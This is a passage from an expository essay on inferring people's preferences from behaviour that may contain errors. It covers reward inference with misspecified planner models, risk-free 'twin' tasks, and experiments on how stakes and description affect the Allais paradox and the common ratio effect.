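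An approximately correct model of how an agent plans is often better than none. Chan and colleagues found that a learner could confuse one kind of short-sightedness (a fixed planning horizon) with another (heavy discounting) and still infer the reward better than a learner that assumed Boltzmann choices. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studied ten people steering a simulated lunar lander, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the assumed planner moved from near-perfect play towards the way these people played.

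Hong and colleagues also proved that a tiny error in the assumed planner can cause a very large error in the inferred reward, but their example requires an agent with a specially constructed bias. Under a further condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the planner. Roughly, the probability of each choice must have a single, clear peak as the reward varies. Limited search can violate this condition. If an agent's search never reaches the orange star, and the agent has no other information about it, the agent behaves the same whatever the star is worth, so even a learner that knows the search procedure exactly cannot infer from its choices how much it would want the star.

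## Data that can separate preference from error

A learner's assumptions about an agent determine which data are worth collecting. Researchers have mainly relied on three: that the agent is close to rational, that it plans the same way whether or not the learner knows its reward, and that its preferences stay the same when someone simplifies the problem.

### Agents that are close to rational

If the agent roughly maximizes its reward, the learner needs no data beyond records of ordinary behavior, which are often plentiful. The Google Maps model of travelers' preferences depends on this assumption, as does most work in the two fields that Rawat and Rust survey. The assumption rules out the possibility that a person always chooses what they like least, but not that they have no preferences at all, so the learner must also assume that the agent has some.

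The assumption that errors are random fails when they are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that treats errors as random can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. Assuming the wrong bias could be worse. A learner that assumes the student is seeking short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

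Noise can help a learner, as can the short-sightedness of the simulated drivers in the previous section. Suppose someone holds the ticket with a 90% chance of $25, and a buyer offers $15 for it. A perfectly rational person keeps the ticket whether it is worth $19 or $22.50 to them, so a learner can't tell the two values apart from their choices. Someone who follows the Boltzmann formula with a precision of 0.2 per dollar keeps it 69% of the time if it is worth $19 to them and 82% of the time if it is worth $22.50. A learner that knows the precision can therefore work out the value from enough repeated choices.

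Chan and colleagues proved an extreme version of this, in which perfectly rational choices reveal nothing about the reward and Boltzmann choices reveal it completely. They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments. Seven made behavior more informative than perfect rationality, given the right strength and enough data. The exception, a bias based on prospect theory, shrinks large gains and losses and gives losses extra weight. It is the closest of the eight to the risk anomalies, although it leaves out probability weighting.

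Hong and colleagues give an example in which a tiny modeling error ruins the inferred reward. The agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, except that under one particular reward it strongly favors a very narrow range of numbers, which happens to include the one the learner observed. The range is too narrow to change the overall policy much, but the observation is overwhelming evidence for that reward, which the learner misses because its model leaves out the bias. There is little reason to expect people to have biases like this.

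For more natural biases, Hong and colleagues bounded how far the agent's policy can depart from the assumed one. If the agent misjudges the probabilities it faces, the bound is proportional to the size of the misjudgment and to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound 100 times looser, so the guarantee is weak for agents that care about the distant future. They also ran simulations on small grids with agents that underestimated the chance of slipping or were too impatient. In these, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the assumed policy.

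Errors in the choice model distort inferred preferences more when the problem is harder. When two options are about equally good, an error of one percentage point in the modeled choice probability shifts the inferred difference in value by 0.02 on an easier problem where β is 2, and by 0.08 on a harder one where β is 0.5. Assuming near-rationality is therefore riskier in hard problems, even if the assumption is equally accurate there.

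### Learning the planner where the reward is known

An experimenter can decide what people want in a task by paying them for the right answer. The learner can then model how their behavior departs from that answer, and use that model to infer the same people's preferences in tasks where the reward is unknown. This works only if people plan the same way in both sets of tasks.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could pick up biases in this way without a list of possible biases. They simulated 12 kinds of agent on small grids, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation or took long detours to avoid it, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of the agents also chose with Boltzmann noise. The learner represented the planner with a neural network, and Shah and colleagues tried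 two settings:

- **Some known rewards.** The learner saw the agent's policy and reward on 7,000 grids, and fitted the network to them. It then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the agent's policies on another 1,000 grids.
- **No known rewards.** The learner first trained the network to imitate a perfectly rational agent. It then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 of the real agent's policies. This setting relies on the agent being close to rational as well as on its planning in the same way on every grid.

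They scored each method by planning perfectly for the inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned. These are the averages over all 12 agents:

| The learner's planner | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann | 79.7% |
| Learned with some known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting near rational | 86.4% |
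| Learned without known rewards, starting from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. When the agent was perfectly rational, the learner that started from scratch inferred almost worthless rewards, even though it correctly predicted 72% of the agent's actions on new grids, compared with 64% for the learner that started near rational.

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues considered their findings mixed because the network was a poor planner. When the agent was perfectly rational, a learner that used an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum, while the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of adapting to biases. Learning did better in their averages than this conclusion suggests. The exact planner assumed an agent without noise,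 and it earned only 8.7% when the agent was rational apart from Boltzmann noise. Over all 12 agents it averaged 71.9%, well below both the planner learned from known rewards and the one that started out near-rational.

Later work suggests that the network planner was the main obstacle. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to infer an agent's reward directly from its behavior, without a planner. On the same benchmark, the network recovered nearly all of the available reward for every kind of agent.

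The method can even learn from behavior that isn't an attempt at the task. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm gestured towards where an object should go, without picking it up. Schwarzer and colleagues inferred a reward from the gestures and trained a new policy on it. This policy scored 0.82 on a scale where 0 means the object got no closer to its goal and 1 means it was there throughout. A policy trained on the true reward scored 0.90. Consistent errors did much less damage than random ones. If an arm always reaches for the mirror image of its goal, a learner that has seen enough examples can reverse the error.

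This takes a lot of data. In a harder version of the task, where the arm circled the wrong place, the score was 0.78 with 1,280 training tasks, each with 10,000 situations labeled with their reward. It was 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labeled situations in each. Both studies used only simulated agents, and few experimenters could collect that much data from people. Estimating one or two numbers is more realistic. Schwarzer and colleagues cite several studies that used known rewards to estimate people's precision or mistaken beliefs, and one that estimated drivers' skill from the knowledge that they don't want to hit obstacles.

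The approach works only if people plan the same way in both sets of tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have special rules of thumb for particular kinds of problem. Schwarzer and colleagues' guarantee also requires behavior and rewards to follow the same distribution in training and in use. As the data grow, the learner's answer approaches the average of the rewards that could explain the behavior, weighted by how common each was in training.

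For lotteries, that weighting could lead the learner to treat risk aversion as error. Suppose an experimenter trains the learner only on tasks without risk, where everyone is trying to earn as many dollars as possible. Every low valuation in training is then a mistake. The learner will treat a low valuation of a lottery as a mistake too, even if the person dislikes risk. To avoid this, the training data would need to include tasks where caution is correct, for example because the experimenter pays people the square root of the points they win.

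### Simple choices as an anchor

A learner that doesn't know any of the rewards can still compare an agent's choices between the same options in simple and complicated forms. Suppose the earlier agent, who was right 88% of the time in an easy problem and 62% in a hard one, was choosing between the same two tickets both times, but they were described more simply in the easy problem. The log odds are 2 and 0.5, so if the agent's preferences haven't changed, its precision must be four times as high in the simple version. The learner can then multiply the log odds from other equally complicated problems by four to put them on the same scale as simple ones.

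If errors are biased, the learner also has to assume that they vanish in the simplest version. Suppose a person values the 90% ticket at $19 when it is shown as 90 boxes out of 100, and at $20 when it is shown as nine boxes out of ten with the average payout printed underneath. The learner takes $20 as the preference and the $1 difference as error. If the simple version still makes the person undervalue the ticket by 50 cents, the learner will mistake that 50 cents for a dislike of risk.

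Simplifying a problem can also change what people want from it. Someone who dislikes owning a ticket they don't understand would dislike the simple version less, so the learner would mistake a real preference for an error. A printed average may also steer people towards that number, in which case $20 partly reflects the experimenter's suggestion.

The learner should compare simple and complicated choices made by the same person. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that researchers usually estimate difficulty from choices pooled across people, where differences in taste can look like difficulty. If 62% of people firmly prefer the first of two tickets and 38% firmly prefer the second, the pooled choices look the same as if everyone found the comparison hard and chose the first ticket 62% of the time. Asking everyone twice would separate the two cases. People with firm preferences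 would repeat their answers, while people who found the comparison hard would change theirs 47% of the time. Researchers can rarely collect enough repeated choices to do this for every pair of options.

The format of the question has to stay the same as well. Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, asked 252 people to value pairs of lotteries with the same expected value, such as a 20% chance of $27 and an 18% chance of $30. They changed only the unit of the valuation, so anyone with stable preferences should have ranked the lotteries the same way each time. On average, people valued the riskier lottery more in every pair when the unit was an amount of money won with a 50% chance, but the safer one more in every pair when it was a chance of winning $40. In the other two formats, the ranking depended on the pair, and the two formats gave opposite rankings.

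Shubatt and Yang attribute these reversals to a pull towards the prices that are hardest to compare with the lottery. They conclude that the level of a valuation is unreliable, but that the difference between two valuations can be informative if both are equally difficult. This approach infers less from the data than taking the answer to the simplest question as the agent's preference, but it doesn't require any question to be free of error.

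A learner also can't assume that people err in the same way when they value tickets as when they choose between them. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 323 experiments, most of which seemed to show that people avoid risk more in choices than in valuations. After allowing for noise and for differences between people, the paper could rule out stable preferences in only 20% of them, even under its strictest assumptions.

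O'Donoghue and colleagues also used data in which the same people gave both choices and valuations, and rejected the hypothesis that preferences were stable in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. Choices showed more risk aversion than valuations in about half of the groups and less in the other half. The test assumes that tastes and noise are normally distributed, and they stress that a rejection may mean that such an assumption is wrong, not that preferences changed. The same caution applies when a learner finds different preferences in simple and complicated problems.

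### Correcting a valuation of $19

A risk-free twin has a known reward and closely resembles the lottery that the learner wants to interpret. The twin of the 90% ticket looks like the ticket but simply pays 90% of $25, or $22.50, for sure. Suppose a person values the twin at $20.50. A dislike of risk can't explain the missing $2, because there is no risk. If the person wants money and the error is a pull towards a default of $12.50, the weight *w* that they put on the true value satisfies

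20.50 = *w* × 22.50 + (1 − *w*) × 12.50,

which gives *w* = 0.8. The same person values the ticket itself at $19. If the same pull affects the ticket, and *v* is what the ticket is really worth to them, then

19 = 0.8 × *v* + 0.2 × 12.50,

so *v* = (19 − 2.50)/0.8 = $20.63. The apparent risk premium was $22.50 − $19 = $3.50, and the corrected one is about $1.87. The person does dislike the risk, but only about half as much as their answer suggested. If someone offers $20 for the ticket, a learner that takes the $19 at face value will sell, and one that makes the correction will refuse.

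The choice of default matters less than one might expect. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the default's direct contribution and leaves

risk premium = (valuation of the twin − valuation of the lottery) / *w*.

The numerator is $1.50 whatever the default is, so the default matters only through *w*. With a default of $10, *w* is 0.84, the ticket is worth $20.71, and the premium is $1.79. Even with a default of $0, the premium is $1.65. The learner can also estimate the default by asking about the twin of a 10% chance of $25. Assuming the weight and the default are the same for both twins, the person should value this one at $4.50 with a default of $12.50 and at $3.70 with a default of $10.

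Imprecise answers are a bigger problem. If both valuations come from price lists with one-dollar steps, each could be wrong by 50 cents. A twin valued at $20 and a lottery valued at $19.50 would give a premium of $0.67, while $21 and $18.50 would give $2.94. The learner therefore needs finer steps, repeated answers or several different tickets before it can infer much about one person.

#### Are the errors the same?

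The correction's most important assumption is that the person makes the same errors on the twin as on the lottery. The next table varies the weight on the lottery while keeping the default at $12.50 and the weight on the twin at 0.8.

| Weight on the lottery's true value | Value of the ticket | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | $22.50 | $0 |
| 0.7 | $21.79 | $0.71 |
| 0.8 (same as the twin) | $20.63 | $1.87 |
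| 0.9 | $19.72 | $2.78 |
| 1 (no error) | $19.00 | $3.50 |

People may make larger errors on the twin because it is unfamiliar or because they don't understand the instructions. The true weight on the lottery is then above 0.8, and the correction wrongly attributes some of their dislike of risk to error. If the lottery is harder to value than the twin, the correction is too small, and the person may not mind risk at all. The same two answers are consistent with anything from no risk aversion to the full $3.50, depending on what we assume about the relative size of the errors.

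The learner doesn't always need the weights to be exactly equal. The ticket is worth more than $20 as long as the weight on the lottery is below about 0.87, so the learner can refuse the $20 offer even if the person makes somewhat smaller errors on the lottery than on the twin.

Adding more twins doesn't test the assumption, because it only provides more evidence about how people value twins. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) require a good twin to preserve whatever causes errors in the lottery and to introduce no new causes of error. They point out that checking these conditions by seeing whether people show the same pattern in both tasks would be circular, because that comparison is informative only if the twin is good. Researchers disagree about how well existing twins meet the conditions. *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*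 attributes the similar valuations in Oprea's experiment to confused subjects. Oprea replies in *Oprea response to Banki et al* that even among subjects who made no errors in training, errors on twins are still associated with anomalies in lotteries.

Equal confidence in an answer about a lottery and an answer about a risk-free task would not show that the errors in them are equal, because people mean different things by low confidence. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, Bernheim and colleagues found that people with low confidence often didn't think they could have chosen better. Some were unsure whether their choice would turn out well, and others were close to indifferent. What people meant by low confidence also differed considerably between lotteries and risk-free tasks.

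## Testing whether an anomaly follows difficulty or stakes

A learner can also change the lottery and check whether the anomaly changes. It can raise the stakes by changing only the payoffs, or lower the difficulty by changing only the description. For the choice between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, it could raise the payoffs to $30,000 and $40,000, or show the 80% chance as 4 winning boxes out of 5 instead of 80 out of 100.

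It is tempting to think that errors will shrink when the stakes rise and tastes will not. Neither half of this is reliable.

### A violation made of noise

Suppose an agent obeys expected utility theory and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 2. The safer option is worth 1 more than the riskier one, so the agent picks it 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 88% of the time. Dividing all the winning probabilities by five reduces the value gap to 0.2, and the agent then picks the safer option 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)) = 60% of the time. This drop of 28 percentage points looks like a common ratio effect, as in the first section's example.

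If the agent values every dollar equally, multiplying the payoffs multiplies the value gaps by the same factor:

| Payoffs | Safer option before the cut | Safer option after the cut | Apparent violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 55% | 51% | 4 points |
| Original | 88% | 60% | 28 points |
| Ten times | Almost 100% | 98% | 2 points |

The violation nearly disappears when the payoffs are multiplied by ten. It is also small when they are divided by ten, because the agent then chooses almost at random in both pairs. An experimenter who starts with tiny payoffs and raises them could therefore see the violation grow at first, even if noise causes it. If the agent's utility is the square root of the prize, multiplying the payoffs by ten multiplies the utility gaps by only 3.2. The violation is then still 22 points, and the payoffs must be multiplied by a hundred to reduce it to 2.

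This all assumes that the noise affects the value of each lottery as a whole. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer a model in which the agent's utility function varies from moment to moment, but the agent always maximizes expected utility. Whenever such an agent prefers the sure amount, they would also prefer the safer option after the cut, so the two percentages are equal at any stakes and noise creates no violation. One argument for this model is that an agent with constant noise will sometimes pick a lottery that is plainly worse than the alternative.

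### What each account predicts

Four accounts of an anomaly make different predictions about the two changes:

| Account | Payoffs × 10, same description | Simpler description, same payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | Shrinks, if payoffs were not tiny to begin with | No change |
| Errors that scale with payoffs and grow with complexity | No change | Shrinks |
| Errors that more effort can reduce | Shrinks | Shrinks |
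| A stable taste that breaks expected utility theory | No change, with power utility | No change |

Errors scale with payoffs if, for example, the agent misjudges a ticket's value by a tenth of its prize. The error is then $2.50 for a $25 prize and $25 for a $250 prize, which is the same fraction of the value gap. Errors also scale with payoffs if the agent's estimates are pulled towards half the prize.

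Prospect theory shows how an anomaly caused by a taste can also stay the same when the stakes change. In Tversky and Kahneman's version, the utility of a gain is the prize to the power 0.88. The agent takes a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 if (3,000/4,000)^0.88, which is 0.78, exceeds the weight on an 80% chance. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates put that weight at 0.61, so the agent takes the sure amount. In the second pair, the agent compares the same 0.78 with the weight on a 20% chance divided by the weight on a 25% chance. This ratio is 0.90, so the agent takes the riskier option. At $30,000 and $40,000, the ratio of the prizes is still three quarters, so neither choice changes. An anomaly that does not vary with the stakes could therefore be an error or a taste.

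An anomaly that changes with the stakes could also come from either preferences or errors. If an agent has an unusual taste and some constant noise in its choices, higher stakes reduce the effect of the noise, so the agent makes the unusual choices more consistently and the anomaly grows. Errors can also vary with the stakes in more complicated ways. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, found that the size and even the direction of people's risk premium, relative to the payoff, depended on the stakes. They could explain this with a model in which every departure from risk neutrality comes from imprecise thinking.

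The change of description therefore has to separate complexity errors from tastes, but a new description can also change what people care about. Kahneman and Tversky found that 65% of people preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. They then described the same choice as a two-stage game. Players had a 75% chance of going out in the first stage with nothing, and had to choose in advance between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000 in the second. The final probabilities were identical, but 78% chose the $3,000.

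Perhaps people failed to multiply the probabilities of the two stages, which would be an error. But someone who hates turning down a sure thing might also switch, because only the second description includes one. The same ambiguity affects a broader finding by Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*. In data from 83 experiments, the paradox was more likely when the experimenter presented each lottery as a single list of probabilities than as several stages.

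### Valuations and the common ratio effect

This problem led McGranaghan and colleagues to ask for valuations instead of choices in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*. Participants stated what sure amount was as good as a given chance of $30. They then answered the same question with the probabilities of both prizes, including the sure one, cut to 20%, 40% or 60% of their original values. For example, when the probabilities were cut to 20%, an 80% chance of $30 became a 16% chance, and participants stated what prize would make a 20% chance of winning it just as good.

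Under expected utility theory, the two amounts should be equal. Someone with a real common ratio preference should state a larger amount after the cut, because the smaller prize has lost the attraction of being certain. These are the averages for the 298 participants who faced a cut to a fifth, with two sets of predictions:

| Chance of $30 | Stated before the cut | Stated after the cut | Rise predicted by prospect theory | Amount predicted by a pull towards $15 |
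|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8.86 | $7.31 | $4.76 | $8.04 |
| 20% | $10.75 | $9.46 | $6.40 | $9.78 |
| 50% | $15.95 | $15.99 | $8.54 | $15.00 |
| 80% | $19.54 | $20.55 | $7.84 | $20.22 |
| 90% | $22.78 | $21.31 | $6.36 | $21.96 |

McGranaghan and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the valuations before the cut and used it to predict how much the stated amounts would rise. The predicted rise averaged $6.30 over all 15 combinations of chance and cut. The stated amounts instead fell by 85 cents on average and rose in only three combinations.

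The participants did overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, as in the gains half of the fourfold pattern. If unusual probability weights were the reason, the common ratio preference should have appeared as well. The last column shows predictions for risk-neutral people whose answers drift towards $15, the middle of the price list, with a weight of 0.58 on the true value. The predicted amounts are the same before and after the cut, and they are within a dollar of all ten averages. The pattern in this experiment therefore looks more like an error than a taste, although individuals with opposite tastes could cancel out in the averages.

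Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that noise distorts average valuations unless people are exactly risk-neutral. For example, a person whose utility is the square root of the prize might value a lottery at $16, a utility of 4, if they made no errors. If noise raises or lowers that utility by 0.5, they state $20.25 or $12.25, which averages $16.25. When the probabilities of winning are cut to a fifth, the same noise is five times as large relative to utility, so it shifts their valuation by 2.5 units of utility instead. They then state $42.25 or $2.25, which averages $22.25, and the $6 increase caused by noise looks like a common ratio preference.

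This bias can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found no such preference, since it would have helped them find one. They acknowledge the bias and its direction in their appendix. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that if the noise can differ between the two valuations in other ways, an agent who obeys expected utility theory could produce any pair of positive averages.

#### The same people's choices

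McGranaghan and colleagues also used 60 versions of an ordinary choice between a smaller prize and a chance of $30 with their participants. A statistically significant common ratio effect appeared in ten versions, all with an 80% or 90% chance of winning before the probabilities were cut. The reverse effect appeared in five, all with a 20% or 50% chance.

Constant noise can explain some of the reversals. In one version, participants chose between a sure $8 and a 50% chance of $30, which they valued at about $13.50. Only 26% took the safer option. Multiplying both probabilities by 0.4 raised that share to 41%. Constant noise should produce this shift when people prefer the riskier option, because a smaller value gap moves their choices towards 50:50.

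But when the alternative to the sure $8 was an 80% chance of $30, 19% took the safer option before the cut and only 4% after it. Constant noise predicts that this share would rise. Either some people value certainty for its own sake, or some follow the rule "take the sure thing" even when they would be happier with the gamble.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid's test counts only cases where the majority changes sides, but noise can still affect the result. Suppose that 60% of a group choose the safer option 88% of the time before the cut and 60% of the time after it, like the agent above, and the other 40% prefer the riskier option so strongly that they always choose it. The safer option then gets 53% of the group's choices before the cut and 36% after it, so the majority changes sides even though everybody obeys expected utility theory. Multiplying the payoffs by ten would expose the effect of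 noise, because the percentages would become 60% and 59% and the majority would no longer change sides.

McGranaghan and colleagues show that most of the published results are consistent with expected utility theory if one allows any mixture of people and noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that almost any result would meet that standard. In their 10,000 simulations of choices by an agent who follows prospect theory, it rejected expected utility theory 3 times, while the majority test rejected it 9,727 times.

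The survey of 143 studies mentioned earlier, *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, concludes that an experimenter's design choices can make the effect appear, disappear or reverse. Even agents with a real common ratio preference show it only for some prizes. In another of Echenique and Tserenjigmid's simulations, an agent that follows prospect theory reversed its choice in 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, and in all 383 the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's expected value.

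*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) later covered a wider range of lotteries and reported regularities that neither expected utility theory nor its leading alternatives explain. An abstract for a Caltech talk on this project describes the common ratio preferences as small but significant. A learner should probably expect some real common ratio preference, but much less than the classic percentages suggest.

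### What happens when the stakes rise

Some clear errors hardly respond to stakes. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems with right answers. One asked for the probability that a woman has breast cancer after a positive mammogram. The answer was about 8%, but people usually guess far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is. Other problems tested logical reasoning or the influence of irrelevant numbers, or had a tempting wrong answer.

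Some students could earn a bonus of $1.30 and others $130, which was more than a month's income for most. The larger bonus made them spend about 40% longer on the problems, but between 40% and 90% of their answers were still wrong. Performance improved significantly only on the questions with a tempting wrong answer. The experiment could rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. Enke and colleagues suggest that more effort helps people resist a first impression, but does not help if they don't know how to solve the problem. If valuing a lottery is hard in the same way, people could also make errors in valuing lotteries even when the stakes are very high.

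Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, raised the stakes in another version of the Allais paradox, also in Nairobi, with 955 students. Their two problems were:

- *X* for sure, or an 89% chance of *X*, a 10% chance of 5*X* and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of *X*, or a 10% chance of 5*X*.

If the utility of nothing is 0, the expected utility of the safer option minus that of the riskier one is 0.11 × *u*(*X*) − 0.1 × *u*(5*X*) in both problems. Because this difference is the same, constant noise should lead the same percentage of people to choose the safer option in both, whatever the stakes and however much people's utilities differ. This makes the test cleaner than one based on the common ratio effect.

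| Payment | *X* | Safer option, first problem | Safer option, second problem | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, low | $0.80 | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 points |
| Real, high | $80 | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Hypothetical, low | $0.80 | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 points |
| Hypothetical, high | $80 | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 points |

At high stakes, when the top prize was worth four to five months' income, the students took longer to decide (a median of 137 seconds instead of 118), but the anomaly did not shrink. This is strong evidence against constant noise and against the idea that people violate expected utility theory only because they have no incentive to think carefully.

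Preferences could explain the increase if utility flattens as prizes grow. With Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights, prospect theory produces the Allais pattern only if *u*(5*X*) is between 1.05 and 1.47 times *u*(*X*). With their power function, the ratio is 4.1 for every *X*, which predicts the riskier choice in both problems at any stakes. A function that flattens faster could put the ratio in the required range when *X* is $80 but not when it is 80 cents. Gneezy and colleagues show that the other main alternatives to expected utility theory can account for an effect of stakes in a similar way.

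However, the difference in percentage points may exaggerate how much the anomaly grew, because nearly everyone gambled at low stakes, which left little room for a difference. In log odds, the scale on which the Boltzmann formula works, the two problems differ by 1.17 at low stakes and 1.00 at high stakes. The same anomaly could have been present at low stakes and become more visible as the students grew more cautious.

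Errors that grow with complexity could also contribute. The riskier option in the first problem has three possible results, and every other lottery has two. If this makes the first problem harder, choices there should be closer to 50:50, as they were at both levels of stakes. Such errors can't push choices past 50%, but 56% of 159 people is not reliably more than half.

Gneezy and colleagues paid each student for a single choice. If an experimenter pays for only one row of a price list, picked at random, even the sure amounts in the list are uncertain, so people who value certainty have less reason to choose them. This might partly explain the result of McGranaghan and colleagues, who paid one participant in five for one of 42 decisions, an average of $1.51 per person.

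Older evidence on incentives mostly compares real payments with imaginary ones. Burke, Carter and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Note on the Allais Paradox and Monetary Incentives*, found significantly fewer violations when the lotteries were real. Blavatskyy and colleagues found the paradox more often with high hypothetical payoffs. These results fit the pattern in Nairobi, where the difference was smaller with real money at each level of stakes but larger when the amounts were high. Making the payment real and lowering the stakes both seem to reduce the anomaly, so an experimenter who replaces a large imaginary prize with a small real one could easily conclude that incentives eliminate it.

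### What happens when only the description changes

The easiest change is to ask a different question about the same lotteries. In *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, Schneider and Shor (2016) asked people to choose between lotteries, price them and rate how happy they would be with them. The most common choices showed the common ratio effect, the most common prices maximized expected value, and the most common happiness ratings were consistently risk-averse. A learner would therefore infer different preferences from each type of answer. *Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* similarly suggests that much of the common ratio effect comes from asking people to choose between two options, although other violations of expected utility theory persisted when people ranked a set of lotteries.

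Several experiments vary the number of outcomes in a lottery, but it is difficult to do this without also changing the risk. *Heterogeneity in Preferences Towards Complexity* (Moffatt, Sitzia and Zizzo, 2015) extended a method from Doron Sonsino and colleagues, which replaces a lottery with one that pays the average of two plays. For example, a 50% chance of $100 becomes a 25% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $50. The new lottery has more outcomes and the same expected value, but half the variance. Someone who dislikes risk should therefore prefer it to the original, and should prefer a sure payment of the same expected value to either lottery.

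In Sonsino's experiment, 36 of 120 people chose the sure payment over the original lottery but the original lottery over the averaged one, as if the extra outcomes had put them off. Only 19 made the opposite pair of choices. Constant noise could explain most of this apparent dislike of complexity. Averaging removes half the variance and a sure payment removes all of it, so a risk-averse person gains less from choosing the averaged lottery and will more often reject it by mistake. If the dislike of risk is proportional to variance and 70% of people take the sure payment, the Boltzmann formula predicts that 60% will take the averaged lottery. Among 120 people, about 33 would then make the first pair of choices and 22 the second.

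Moffatt and colleagues also had people choose between a safer and a riskier lottery that were equally complex. The share who chose the safer one was much the same whether both lotteries had three, six or 27 outcomes. This is evidence against the idea that complexity makes people avoid risk in general. It is also evidence against a model in which complexity only adds noise, since more noise should have moved the choices towards 50:50. However, with 80 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

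In *Complexity aversion in risky choices and valuations*, Oberholzer, Olschewski and Scheibehenne (2024) compared two-outcome lotteries with seven-outcome lotteries that had the same expected value, spread and skewness. Even this doesn't isolate the effect of a more complex description, because adding outcomes while holding the spread and skewness fixed also widens the range between the best and worst prizes. They therefore used a second set of lotteries in which adding outcomes left the range the same but reduced the spread.

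People chose the lotteries with seven outcomes less often, but the effect on valuations was smaller and less consistent. Oberholzer and colleagues suggest that this is because people choosing between lotteries can avoid evaluating a complex option by taking the simple one, while people naming a price can't. In line with this, people who spent a larger share of their time looking at the complex option avoided it less, although decision speed did not predict the effect. Participants' estimates of the lotteries' averages showed no evidence that complexity made them see the prizes as smaller. Oberholzer and colleagues therefore call the effect a preference, although it may only be a preference for avoiding effort.

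Listing one outcome of a lottery as two identical outcomes doesn't change the payoffs or their total probabilities. Moffatt and colleagues cite several studies in which this made a lottery more appealing, perhaps because people saw "more ways to win". Preferences that depend only on prizes and their probabilities can't explain the effect, so it is one of the clearer cases of error, unless people enjoy having more ways to win the same amount.

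Experimenters can also make the numbers harder to work with. Wendle's master's thesis, *Complexity and Choice under Risk* (2025), expressed prizes in tokens and varied the exchange rate, so that $12 might appear as 12 tokens worth $1 each or 80 tokens worth 15 cents each. People found the choices with awkward exchange rates more complex, but they chose between lotteries and sure amounts in the same way. Wendle takes this as a challenge to the claim that complexity drives the main risk anomalies.

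The exchange rate affects only the step of converting tokens into dollars, which people may do slowly but correctly. If they go wrong when combining the prizes with the probabilities, the anomaly should be about equally large at every exchange rate. That result would still be a fair challenge to any account in which all extra arithmetic has the same effect.

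## Do risk anomalies survive when the risk is removed?

Changing a lottery's stakes or description leaves the risk in place, so people's preferences can usually explain how they respond. A risk-free twin of the lottery rules out that explanation because it has a right answer. Oprea gave people lotteries and risk-free twins that looked alike to test whether the anomalies would disappear when the risk was removed.

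### The same boxes with and without risk

Each lottery was a set of 100 boxes, as in the first section, and paid the contents of one random box. Its twin, which Oprea calls a "deterministic mirror", paid the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for the 90% ticket. Each subject valued a set of 12 lotteries and the set of their 12 twins. The order of the two sets was random, and subjects didn't know during the first set that a second would follow.

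Ten of the lotteries offered a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% chance of winning or losing $25. The other two measured loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. In one, half of the boxes took $10 from the subject and half paid a prize, and subjects showed how large the prize had to be for them to accept the boxes over $0. The twin pays half the difference between the prize and $10. Someone who insists on a prize of at least $16 in the twin therefore turns down a certain $2 when the prize is $14.

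The anomalies mostly persisted without risk. In the main group of 184 people, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the twins as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. In every task, the median difference between a subject's valuations of the lottery and its twin was zero. If the pattern came purely from tastes for risk, people should show it in lotteries but not in twins, but only 14% did.

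People who showed the anomalies strongly in twins also tended to show them strongly in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. In both tasks, the anomalies were stronger among people who decided quickly, gave different answers when a task was repeated, or did badly on puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Three quarters of subjects said they used the same or mostly the same strategy for both tasks.

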